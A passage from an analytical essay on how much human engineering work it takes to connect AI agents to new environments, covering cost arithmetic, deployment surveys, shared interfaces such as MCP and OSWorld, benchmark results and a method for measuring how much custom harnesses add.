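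$$C(n,q)-C(n-1,q)=c_n(q)$$

Suppose one team builds a custom harness for each environment, spending 100 hours on shared code and then 120 hours per environment. Another team spends 1,000 hours on an environment-agnostic agent and then 20 hours per environment. For two environments, the custom approach takes 340 hours and the general one takes 1,040. For twenty, the custom approach takes 2,500 hours and the general one takes 1,400. Both take 1,180 hours for nine environments.

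A firm with two programs should choose the custom approach, even though each additional program takes 120 hours of work with that approach and only 20 with the general agent.

Upkeep can change the result a lot. If each custom connection needs 30 hours of repairs a year and each general one needs 5, the work for each added environment over three years rises to 210 hours with a custom connection and 35 with a general one. The general agent now takes less total work from the sixth environment onward.

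The level of performance matters even more. Suppose the 20 hours of preparation brought the general agent only to 60%, and reaching 80% takes another 90 hours in each environment. Excluding upkeep, each new environment then takes 110 hours at the 80% level, and a developer who reports only the 20 hours is giving the figure for 60%. At 80%, twenty environments would take 3,200 hours, more than the custom approach, and the general agent wouldn't catch up until the ninetieth.

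In some environments, an agent may never reach the required level, however much work people do. For example, an agent might reach 80% in nine environments after 20 hours of human work each, but never reach it in a tenth. Averaging the nine successes would hide the failure. It is better to set a limit in advance, say 200 hours, and report both the median hours and the number of environments in which the engineers gave up.

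The order in which environments are connected also matters. After connecting five web shops, a developer will have a lot of reusable shop code and may sensibly move it into the shared harness. The sixth shop then takes very little new work, but the first terminal may take as much as it would have before. Needing little new work is evidence of generality only if the next environment differs from the earlier ones. For the same reason, testers hold out whole genres when they measure transfer.

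### Hours, lines of code and computing

Person-hours measure human work most directly, but they are awkward to collect because engineers have to log their time as they go, by item and by environment. An hour of a senior engineer's time also isn't worth the same as an hour of a warehouse clerk's. Multiplying hours by wages accounts for that difference, but the tester has to publish the hours too, because otherwise moving the work to a city with lower wages would look like technical progress.

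Lines of code are far easier to count, because many harnesses are public. ICLR Blogposts uses line counts to compare two small general agents with two large specialised ones. One pair ran on ASTA Bench, a set of scientific research tasks, and the other on SWE-Bench Verified. ReAct is a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| Test | Agent | Model | Score | Cost per task | Lines of code |
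|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTA Bench | ASTA-v0 (specialised) | Five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 53% | $3.40 | over 13,000 |
| ASTA Bench | ReAct (general) | GPT-5 | 44% | $0.31 | 358 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Agent (specialised) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 67% | about $2.50 | 4,161 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Mini SWE-Agent (general) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 65% | $0.37 | 131 |

The software comparison is better because both agents use the same model. The agent with about 4,000 more lines of code scored two points higher, or roughly ten of the benchmark's 500 issues, and cost nearly seven times as much per task. In the science comparison, ReAct used GPT-5, which was newer than any of the models in ASTA-v0. The nine-point gap therefore reflects differences in both the harness and the model, and probably understates how useful the specialised harness was.

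The line counts cover a single file for each small agent, all the Python files in one folder for SWE-Agent, and one component of ASTA-v0, the Paper Finder. That component alone has 13,000 lines, so the whole system is larger. By itself, the Paper Finder scored 21% on the benchmark's literature tasks, where ReAct scored 53%. A program built to find papers can't be expected to do much else with them, but the result does show that thousands of lines of code can produce something quite narrow.

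Even with careful counting, lines of code are a weak proxy for effort. A programmer may spend months discovering that 131 lines are enough, while a coding agent can produce a thousand lines in minutes. Counting Python files also leaves out instructions in other kinds of file, so a team could lower its count by moving the same rules into a long prompt. It also leaves out libraries other people wrote and the work of collecting data, obtaining permissions and checking results.

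A more basic problem for measuring integration cost is that the counts give the size of the whole agent, which combines $F$ with $c_1$, and neither comparison moves an agent into a second environment. ICLR Blogposts concludes that general agents are cheaper to develop, which may well be true, but these tables show only that small agents can do nearly as well as large ones in one environment. It would be more useful to count the lines, including lines of prompt, that people add or change when they move an agent from software repair to web shopping.

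Computing costs should also be recorded, in separate columns. Training for a particular environment needs machine time and, usually, people to collect examples. It must be repeated when the company changes models, which is one reason 14 of the 20 teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed used models without any extra training. A model company may also have trained on copies of popular accounting programs. Part of the work in $c_i$ was then done before the customer arrived, and the customer's engineers will find the program misleadingly easy to connect.

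The cost of inference, the computing a model does each time it runs, grows with use rather than with the number of environments. Each task costs $3.09 less with ReAct than with ASTA-v0. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that difference would pay for about 3 hours of engineering after 100 tasks and 309 hours after 10,000. Combining inference and engineering costs into a single figure is therefore reasonable for a customer who knows how many tasks to expect, but not for a benchmark.

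### Evidence from organisations

No large survey seems to have measured the hours of human work each new environment requires. The closest is a study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot.

Much of the work was custom. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their own harness, often because they needed to connect it to private databases and infrastructure. Custom harnesses were less common in the survey, where about 61% of deployed systems used a ready-made framework, though fewer than 30 teams answered that question. Sixteen of the 20 teams had also fixed the sequence of steps in advance. For instance, an AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies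 risks, and it decides only how to do each step.

People also drafted the prompts by hand in 79% of surveyed systems, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. Half the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens, so writing them may not have taken long. But 12% were longer than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that these grow over time as teams add exceptions, policies and guardrails.

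Testing may have taken the most work. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Teams in fields with little public data spent months collecting and labelling examples. A company that automates communications couldn't use a standard test because every client had its own tools and local way of speaking. Another team adjusted the agent's settings by hand for each client.

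These results show that most of the items in the account book recur in practice, but not how large they are. They probably understate the difficulty, since they cover only deployed systems and leave out projects that people abandoned because integration cost too much. They also date from about a year ago, when the leading models in these systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. And a fixed sequence of steps doesn't prove that the model couldn't have planned its own, since the teams said they wanted control and an insurer might give a new clerk the same checklist.

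For its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 in which business customers' software called its model Claude, and sorted them by task. Tasks with 1% longer inputs had outputs that were 0.38% longer on average, so doubling the input went with about 30% more output. Treating long outputs as a rough sign of complexity, Anthropic concludes that complex tasks need disproportionately more context, and that access to information may limit businesses more than the model's abilities do.

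Its example is persuasive. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude needs to read the code, which is usually all in one place. To plan how to sell to an important client, it may need the customer database and unwritten knowledge that only the account managers have. People have to collect that knowledge, and much of this work must be repeated at each company.

The statistic is less persuasive than the example. Input length explains only about 29% of the differences in output length between tasks, and a long output may be easy to produce. More importantly, the data show that long inputs accompany long outputs, but they include only requests that businesses sent, so they don't show that firms without the right information tried and failed.

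Anthropic has better evidence that inference prices aren't the main obstacle. After controlling for the type of task, it found that tasks costing 10% more were used only about 3% less. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues likewise heard from teams that running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the experts whose time the agents saved. If so, cheaper computing alone would do little to bring agents into new environments. Anthropic's January 2026 update reported that business use became more concentrated on the most common tasks between August and November 2025. If new kinds of work had suddenly become easy to connect, one would expect use to become less concentrated, although fast growth in programming could also explain the pattern.

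### Engineers inside the customer's office

AI companies' hiring suggests that integration still takes a lot of work. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation and builds the vendor's product into the customer's systems. Job advertisements for these engineers on Indeed rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026).

The largest AI companies followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a subsidiary for this work with more than $4 billion of initial investment and, through the purchase of a consulting firm, about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Their job is to connect OpenAI's models to customers' "data, tools, controls, and business processes", which covers much of the account book. In July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that a second acquisition would bring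 the number of engineers into the hundreds. Anthropic's joint venture, Ode, has about 160 senior engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Constantin's *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (2026) describes a $1 billion Amazon Web Services unit that will start with "thousands" of engineers, working in groups of five or six with one customer at a time.

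A group of five working full time for twelve weeks would spend 2,400 hours on one customer. The group size is Amazon's, but the twelve weeks are invented because the company hasn't said how long a typical project lasts, which is the figure a tester would most like to have.

The hiring boom alone is weak evidence of whether each new connection takes more or less work. If the hours per customer halved while the number of customers tripled, vendors would still need 50% more engineers. OpenAI and Amazon announced these units before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so their plans can't refute Brockman's claim that the connector era is ending.

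Companies also use forward deployed engineers for software other than AI agents. Palantir, a data-analysis company, invented the role before language models could do office work of any kind, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers (Orosz, 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*). Installing any complicated software in a large organisation means dealing with old databases, unusual procedures and people who disagree about what the new system is for.

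### What a new employee would also need

Some of the work recorded in the account book is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks generality. A security officer will want to approve an agent's access to medical records, just as they would a new nurse's. For each item, the table below compares the agent with a competent newcomer, as the first section did. The hours are invented and count only other people's work, not the newcomer's time spent learning or the agent's running time.

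| Item | Agent | New employee | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access and permissions | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Observations and actions | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Written instructions | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Tools | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Memory and control logic | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Extra training | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Tests that judge success | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Upkeep in the first year | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| **Total** | **165** | **42** | **123** |

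In this example, a person would also have needed 42 of the agent's 165 hours. The other 123 are excess, and the items with the largest excess are the ones to examine for an explanation. An employee can read the screen as it is, so the 25 hours for observations and actions suggest that there is something the agent can't do or that its developers don't trust it to do.

The 35 extra hours of testing are harder to interpret. The agent may need them because it makes errors that no sensible employee would make. It may also need them because of its workload. An agent might process ten thousand orders a day, and a firm would be reckless to let even a very capable system act at that scale without careful testing. A tester can separate these two causes by asking how much testing the firm would require for an agent with the same workload and an employee's error rate.

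Security measures divide in a similar way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe a team that gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it, which is roughly how the firm would treat an assistant. Another team they describe built an extra layer of software to hide the details of the live system from its agent, which few firms would do for a new engineer. A budget would list both as "security", but only the second is mostly a cost of using an agent.

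The same problem affects a figure from a study of AI in companies. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments. In 77% of cases, the hardest challenges were change management, data quality and process redesign, according to the summary in MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*. Some of these challenges may still reflect the agents' own limitations. Firms have to persuade staff to use almost any new system. Untidy data would slow down a person too, but a person can ask a colleague what an unclear column heading means. A firm may redesign a process because the old one was bad, or because the agent couldn't follow it. The study also leaves out unsuccessful deployments, where the technology was most likely to have been the problem.

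Engineers give a different ranking. When Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked practitioners with deployed agents to pick their biggest challenge from five categories, 38% chose technical performance, including reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. Process redesign wasn't an option, and engineers are more likely than executives to notice technical faults, so both studies can be right about what their respondents found difficult.

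### Whether organisational change sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities will. They take AI's potential seriously and expect it to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing could also become faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

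The example fits the comparison with a new employee, because a drug discovered by a chemist would need the same trials. The years of waiting therefore aren't part of the work of integrating the AI. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents could come to need far less work to connect with little visible effect on hospitals or the economy for some time. Slow adoption would then be weak evidence that agents are narrow, as heavy spending on deployment already is.

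But the amount of organisational change a department needs depends partly on the agent's capability. Among the deployed systems in the 2025 survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reorganising a department around those interventions may take months of meetings, and the department needs to do it partly because the agent makes mistakes. A more reliable agent would require less reorganisation. Some apparent institutional inertia may therefore be a sensible response to the current models, and would fade as they improved.

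Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. This is a limit on what the agents can do, rather than on how fast institutions can adapt. How easily results can be checked also affects how much human work it takes to judge success. A programming team can run the code to see whether it works, while the insurance team in the 2025 interviews learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Where nobody can write an automatic check, people have to keep judging the work for as long as the system is in use.

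Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the opposing view, that a sufficiently capable AI would remove such bottlenecks. Within one company, part of this is plausible. An agent could interview the account managers, tidy the database and draft the tests, all of which now take up people's time. It couldn't so easily grant itself access to the medical records or take the blame if something went wrong. Their article announces a research programme and reports few results, so it doesn't establish how much of the delay comes from each kind of bottleneck.

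A firm could estimate the split by recording calendar time as well as hours. Suppose twenty weeks pass between the decision to use an agent and its first day of work. Engineers spend three weeks connecting it and two correcting its mistakes, and for the other fifteen weeks everyone waits for approvals, contracts and staff training. Even a perfect agent would save only five weeks. If the next model cuts those five weeks to one and the other fifteen stay the same, the firm will still wait sixteen weeks, although engineering time has fallen by 80%.

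## How shared interfaces change the cost of connection

If $M$ agents must work in $N$ environments without a common interface, people may need to write up to $M\times N$ adapters, which are pieces of software that each translate between one agent and one environment. If everyone agrees on one interface, each agent's developer and each environment's owner write one adapter to it, for a total of about $M+N$.

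Connecting 10 agents to 50 environments takes 500 adapters without a common interface and 60 with one. If each adapter takes 40 hours to build, the common interface reduces the work from 20,000 hours to 2,400. Adding a 51st environment would require ten more adapters without the common interface, but only one with it.

The saving shrinks if some environments don't fit the interface. Suppose ten of the 50 environments depend on live video and the interface carries only text. Each of the ten agents then needs a special adapter for each of those ten environments, so the total is $10+40+100=150$ adapters.

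A common interface doesn't save work when there is only one agent. Connecting that agent to 50 environments takes 50 adapters without the interface and 51 with it, although the environments' owners now write 50 of the 51. The interface saves work when many agents use the same environment adapter, so a tester should record both the 40 hours it took to write the adapter and the number of agents that share it.

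### From game rules to screenshots

Interfaces differ in how much they leave for the agent to work out.

| Interface | What the environment's owner supplies | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | The complete rules in formal logic | A good strategy |
| Gym | Code that accepts actions and returns observations and rewards | Which actions earn rewards |
| Universe | A program on a remote desktop, and a way to read its score | What is on the screen, and which clicks and keys earn rewards |
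| Terminal | A program that accepts typed commands | Which commands exist and what their output means |
| Model Context Protocol | A list of tools with descriptions | Which tools to use, and in what order |
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | Nothing beyond what human users get | Where everything is, what it does and whether each action worked |

General Game Playing began as a competition at Stanford University in 2005. The organisers describe each game in a logical language, specifying the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and each player's final score. The programs receive this description shortly before play starts, and their developers can't adjust them for the game. Adding a game therefore requires no extra work from the developers. Unlike an agent in ARC-AGI-3, a program with the full rules doesn't have to discover how the game works, and it can simulate thousands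 of games before its first move. The method is also hard to extend to a web shop, because the owner would have to write every rule of the website in logic.

OpenAI's Gym, released in April 2016, was a library of practice environments for reinforcement learning that all used the same basic commands. One command starts a new attempt, and another carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. Gym standardised the commands but not the information that passes through them. Its pole-balancing task returns four numbers and accepts two actions, while an Atari game returns a picture and accepts up to 18. A neural network built for one doesn't work with the other, so researchers could reuse their training code but usually had to train a new network for each environment.

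In December 2016 OpenAI tried to remove this difference too. Universe put more than a thousand games and browser tasks behind a remote desktop, so that every environment sent the agent pixels and accepted mouse and keyboard input. OpenAI hoped that a single agent would use its experience in some environments to master others quickly. By 2018 the company had abandoned Universe in favour of Gym Retro, a collection of old console games. Universe's programs ran in real time, so agents couldn't practise at high speed, and connection delays made it harder to tell which action had caused which result. OpenAI also had to read many of the scores off the screen with image recognition. The biggest obstacle was probably that the agents learned mostly by trial and error, and random clicking almost never completes a task like booking a flight. Today's computer-use agents have much the same interface as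 Universe, but models that could make good use of it didn't exist until years after its release.

Programmers have been writing software for the terminal for decades, so the owners of many environments have already done their share of the work of connecting them to AI systems. A language model can read the help pages and error messages directly, and one terminal tool can start thousands of programs. But plenty of office software has no useful commands. Gao, Bu and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Generalist Virtual Agents* that a terminal's text doesn't show how the elements of a page are arranged, which makes it harder to act on a particular one.

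Of these interfaces, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, most closely matches the arithmetic above. For example, the owner of a warehouse program can set up a server that lists tools, such as one that looks up a parcel, and describes what each tool does and what information it needs. Any agent whose harness supports MCP can then read the list and call the tools. Older assistants such as Siri and Cortana matched spoken requests to each program's own commands, and Gao and colleagues note that people had to keep updating the assistants as the programs changed. With MCP, the program's owner still has to keep the server up to date, but each update works for every agent that supports MCP.

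In practice, agents support only parts of the protocol. An MCP server can offer tools, resources (such as documents) and prompts (reusable instruction templates). ICLR Blogposts compared five widely used agents and frameworks and found that all supported tools, but only Claude Code supported resources and only OpenAI's Agents SDK supported prompts. If the warehouse's owner publishes its returns policy as a resource, four of the five will need extra code to read it.

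### Software that needs no adapter

An agent that uses the screen, mouse and keyboard needs no adapter from the environment's owner, who has already built an interface for people. Each of the ten agents still needs software to capture screenshots and carry out clicks, but the 50 environments need no adapters, so the total falls from 60 to 10.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of this approach, contains 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. The agent sees the screen and sends mouse and keyboard actions, with a limit of 15 steps in the original tests. When it finishes, a script checks the result, for example whether it has deleted Amazon's cookies. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes them only by recognising that.

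Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24%. That score overstated how well models could use a screen, because GPT-4 received the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and windows that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. With screenshots alone, the best score was 5.8%. Xie and colleagues nevertheless argued that screenshots should be the ultimate interface, because many programs don't provide a good accessibility tree.

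Later results support their argument well. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, according to DevStyler. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without an accessibility tree or the option of acting through code, and the best agent of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The last two scores are well above the human baseline, but that baseline came from newcomers working on the original version, and people who used LibreOffice every day would probably have done better.

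The tasks were also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. In the first tests, in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. Most failures happened because agents forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user or didn't check their work, rather than because they had trouble with buttons and menus.

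Later scores are higher, but they include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it finished. Steel.dev lists an agent from the company Simular that scored 73.0% with partial credit but fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial-credit score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. Completion has probably improved a lot since June, but these figures can't show exactly how much because the tasks, grading and harnesses differ.

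Even with screen control, researchers also have to build ways to judge whether an agent succeeded. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours preparing OSWorld, or nearly five hours per task, and about two of those five hours went to writing and testing the task's check. Agents could use the programs without an adapter, but the researchers sometimes needed one to inspect the results, which meant opening special access ports in Chrome or writing an extension for the code editor VS Code.

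### Screen control compared with tools

If a company can connect an agent through the screen without an adapter, the remaining reason to build tools is that they might work better. Several studies have compared screen control and tools and found different results.

The test suite *MCPWorld* (2025) ran an agent with the screen alone, with MCP tools alone, and with both. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to OSWorld and let models choose between a tool and a mouse or keyboard action at every step. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck compared screen control with text commands in four programs they had written for robotics and computer vision contests.

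| Study | Agent or task | Screen only | Tools or commands only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *MCPWorld* | Average over all tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenAI o3, 15 steps | 8.3% | – | 20.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, 50 steps | 40.1% | – | 43.3% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Navigating a 3D scene | 85.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Navigating with a guide | 63.4 | 67.4 | – |
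| Aggarwal and Welleck | Selecting parts of a 3D scan | 28.1 | 26.7 | – |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Selecting objects in a video | 94.6 | 95.8 | – |

The November comparison is the fairest, because the model, the task and the available operations were the same for both interfaces. The scores differed by at most four points, and the model scored higher with the screen in two of the four programs. However, Aggarwal and Welleck designed all four programs for an agent to use, so the result may not extend to an old accounting program with crowded menus.

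In the other two studies, the set of operations may matter more than the type of interface. An agent with only MCP tools can do only what somebody has written a tool for, which may explain why it came last in *MCPWorld*. In the OSWorld study, by contrast, Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and turned the 72 working solutions into tools. They combined these with 192 existing tools, and reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that suited only one task. Some of the remaining tools still came from the test, so the gains are probably larger than a company would get from tools written before anyone knew the tasks.

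Tools have a clearer advantage in speed. Jia and colleagues note that installing an extension in VS Code takes at least four actions on the screen but one with a tool. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that agents typing commands needed roughly half as many steps as agents using the screen, and succeeded more often. But the 45 tasks came from a set called the "CLI-Advantage Suite" (CLI means command-line interface), and the two groups of agents used different models. The large gap in success therefore doesn't show how much using the screen reduced the agents' success.

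Long tasks can be expensive to run. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with about $26 for GPT-5.5, which completed 13% of tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs rather than on the screen, which may have helped keep its costs down. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the price gap doesn't measure the cost of screen control. GPT-5.5's approach does show that a high "computer use" score can come partly from working around the screen.

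A firm can choose between the interfaces by comparing the cost of building a tool with the saving on each task. If a tool takes 40 hours to build at $100 an hour and saves $2 per task, it pays for itself after 2,000 tasks. For a program that staff open twice a month, the firm should let the agent use the screen, even if that is slower.

### Why benchmarks resist a single agent

Running one agent on many benchmarks still isn't easy, because there are many shared interfaces and benchmarks use different ones, as the previous section showed with Tau-Bench, WebArena and Terminal-Bench. Benchmarks also differ in how they report whether the agent succeeded. ICLR Blogposts notes that SWE-Bench marks an issue as "resolved", the app-based benchmark AppWorld has a field called "success", and Tau-Bench gives a reward of 1. Of the three, only Tau-Bench reports what the agent cost to run.

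The post sorts existing evaluations into five levels, according to how freely a tester can combine agents and environments.

| Level | What a tester can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a model's separate replies, without an environment | GSM8K (school mathematics), BFCL (calling tools) |
| 2 | Test an agent in one kind of interactive environment | Tau-Bench, WebArena |
| 3 | Run many benchmarks from one system, with an agent set up for each | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
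| 4 | Run one agent in many environments that share an interface | BrowserGym (web browser), Harbor (terminal) |
| 5 | Run any agent in any environment, through whichever interface the agent normally uses | None when the post appeared |

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a common system to run nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They estimate that setting up one benchmark could previously take a person-week, and that their system cut the time from weeks to hours. This is one of the few published estimates of the work integration takes, although it covers benchmarks that other researchers had already built and not a company's private software.

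An agent can join the leaderboard if it has one function that accepts a task and returns an answer. This standardises how the tester starts the agent and collects its results, but not how the agent clicks, types or calls tools in between. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues therefore used custom harnesses for most benchmarks. They also built a "generalist" harness and ran it on three of the nine benchmarks, one each in software repair, customer service and reproducing scientific results. The claim in ICLR Blogposts that the leaderboard can't run the same agent across benchmarks is therefore slightly unfair, but three benchmarks are far too few to measure breadth.

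Connections still needed maintenance even with a common system. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses stopped working. The researchers also left out cybersecurity, one of the five domains they had planned to cover, because its benchmarks were too hard to integrate. The leaderboard therefore favours environments that are easy to connect.

Level 4 allows fairer comparisons, but only between agents that suit its interface. Harbor tests everything through a terminal, so an agent designed around MCP tools can't use them in the normal way. For level 5, ICLR Blogposts proposes a "meta-protocol", which would define the task, the possible actions, the observations and the end of an attempt without specifying how they reach the agent. Translators would then present the same environment as a web page, a terminal or a set of tools.

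If the translators work automatically, 10 agents, 50 environments and three kinds of interface would need about 63 pieces of software. If people have to build each environment's three versions by hand, the environments alone would need 150. The three versions may also differ in difficulty. For example, a tool called "find cheapest kettle" does much of the work that an agent using the shop's web page would have to do itself. The post therefore sensibly calls for environments with no hints about strategy and no helpers that make up for an agent's weaknesses.

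### When the environment changes instead of the agent

The same problem makes a fall in integration time hard to interpret. Suppose connecting an agent takes 20 hours if a program has an MCP server and 120 hours if it doesn't. If the share of programs with a server rises from 10% to 80%, the average falls by almost two-thirds, from 110 hours to 40, even if the model hasn't changed.

Aggarwal and Welleck entered their agent in four contests and won first, second, third and sixth places. They used the same harness and system prompt each time and changed only the software that the agent operated. This is an achievement for a general agent and good evidence that one harness can work in very different programs. But the contests still took custom engineering, which went into the environment. Aggarwal and Welleck had written the software for the contests, and it did a lot of specialised work. For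 the video contest, it included SAM3, a separate model that outlines an object when the agent clicks on it and then follows the object through the video. The agent decided which objects to select and whether the result looked right.

A tester can separate the two kinds of progress by keeping a copy of the software from before anyone adapted it, and running both the old and the new model on both versions. The harness should stay the same and use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The scores below are invented.

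| | Original software | Adapted software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 30% | 60% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

A company that ran the old model on the original software last year and the new model on the adapted software this year would report a rise from 30% to 75%. Only 15 of those 45 points would come from the model. The column for the original software is the one to follow over time, because only the model changes in it.

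The software should also be unfamiliar to the model, which rules out LibreOffice. A room-booking program that a county library commissioned in 2009, with no MCP server, no commands and no manual online, would be a better choice. The tester can give the agent and some human newcomers the same one-page introduction and tasks. The tester should use several such programs, since one might happen to resemble common software.

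Even this check doesn't account for owners who make their software harder for agents to use. Gao and colleagues describe commercial websites that deliberately obscure the structure of their pages to prevent automated copying, and *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of email, banking and other services partly because live sites block automated visitors. If more sites took such measures, integration costs would rise even while models improved. Testers should therefore record attempts blocked by a site separately from those in which the agent reaches the page but can't work out what to do.

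## Measuring how much a custom harness still adds

To measure how much of a score comes from engineers' work on the harness, a tester runs an environment-agnostic agent and an agent with a custom harness, using the same model, reasoning setting and environments for both so that only the harness differs. The specialisation gap is the second agent's score minus the first's.

A single gap can mislead because the engineers may have designed the custom harness around the environments in the test. The tester therefore needs at least three groups of environments. In this example, the scores are invented, and the engineers wrote the custom harness while studying ten puzzle games.

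| | The ten games | New puzzle games | Office software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Custom harness | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Environment-agnostic agent | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Specialisation gap (points) | 35 | 20 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 15 points in the new games, so those points came from knowledge of the original ten games. The other 20 points come from something that helps in puzzle games but not in office software. If the custom harness had also scored ten points higher in the office software, it would have contained a general improvement that any agent could adopt.

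The ARC Prize Foundation describes these two effects as kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers use their knowledge of the public ARC-AGI-3 games to train a system or design its harness, then test it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when they prepare the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on imitations of them or writing strategies for such games into the harness. Testing on hidden games can reveal only the first kind, so the table also includes office software.

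### One agent in three kinds of environment

Rodionov did much of this in September and October 2026. The agent was built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run commands, write Python programs and keep files in a workspace. A short script starts Codex, tells it to read a description of the environment, and sends it back to work if it stops too early. The code, prompts and tools stayed the same across 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 labyrinths from the AGI Maze collection, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In AGI Maze, the player moves through a grid described in text, finds a key, collects the treasure and looks for the exit.

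A framework called EnvTraverse connects the agent to all three, using a written description of each environment and a shared format for actions and observations. Any change to the description or the available actions creates a new version of the environment, so two agents' results are comparable only if both used the same version. The format also supports very different kinds of task, including the games, which pause until the agent's next move, and Terminal-Bench, where programs keep running while the model generates its next action.

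Rodionov compared two versions of the agent that differed in one instruction. In Baseline, the instruction to Codex was "Continue working until you have completed your task." In Stop-and-report, the instruction was to continue as long as it could "proceed confidently", and otherwise to stop and report the problem. Nobody read these reports, and the script replied automatically with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description if necessary.

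The table shows how many points Stop-and-report gained or lost compared with Baseline. Each figure is the difference between averages over two or three complete runs. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are increasing levels of reasoning.

| Model and reasoning level | ARC-AGI-3 | Single labyrinths | Labyrinths after tutorials | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, high | +7.3 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
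| GPT-5.5, xhigh | +1.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | +6.5 | +2.9 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | +1.4 | +2.5 | +5.2 | −1.5 |

The labyrinths are the most informative test of the new instruction. Rodionov developed it through experiments with ARC-AGI-3 and didn't use AGI Maze scores to choose it, so the labyrinths were held-out environments for this change. Gains in seven of eight comparisons are fairly good evidence that the instruction also helps outside ARC games.

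The smallest differences don't mean much. The largest change on Terminal-Bench amounts to only two tasks, at 1.1 points each, while three Baseline runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh ranged from 79.8% to 87.6%. The AGI Maze score gives full marks for finishing within 70% of the benchmark's suggested number of moves. Rodionov also adopted this threshold only during the analysis, based on eight mazes played by one practised person. With Stop-and-report, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning scored slightly higher on this measure but solved fewer single labyrinths within the full suggested number of moves (50 instead of 54).

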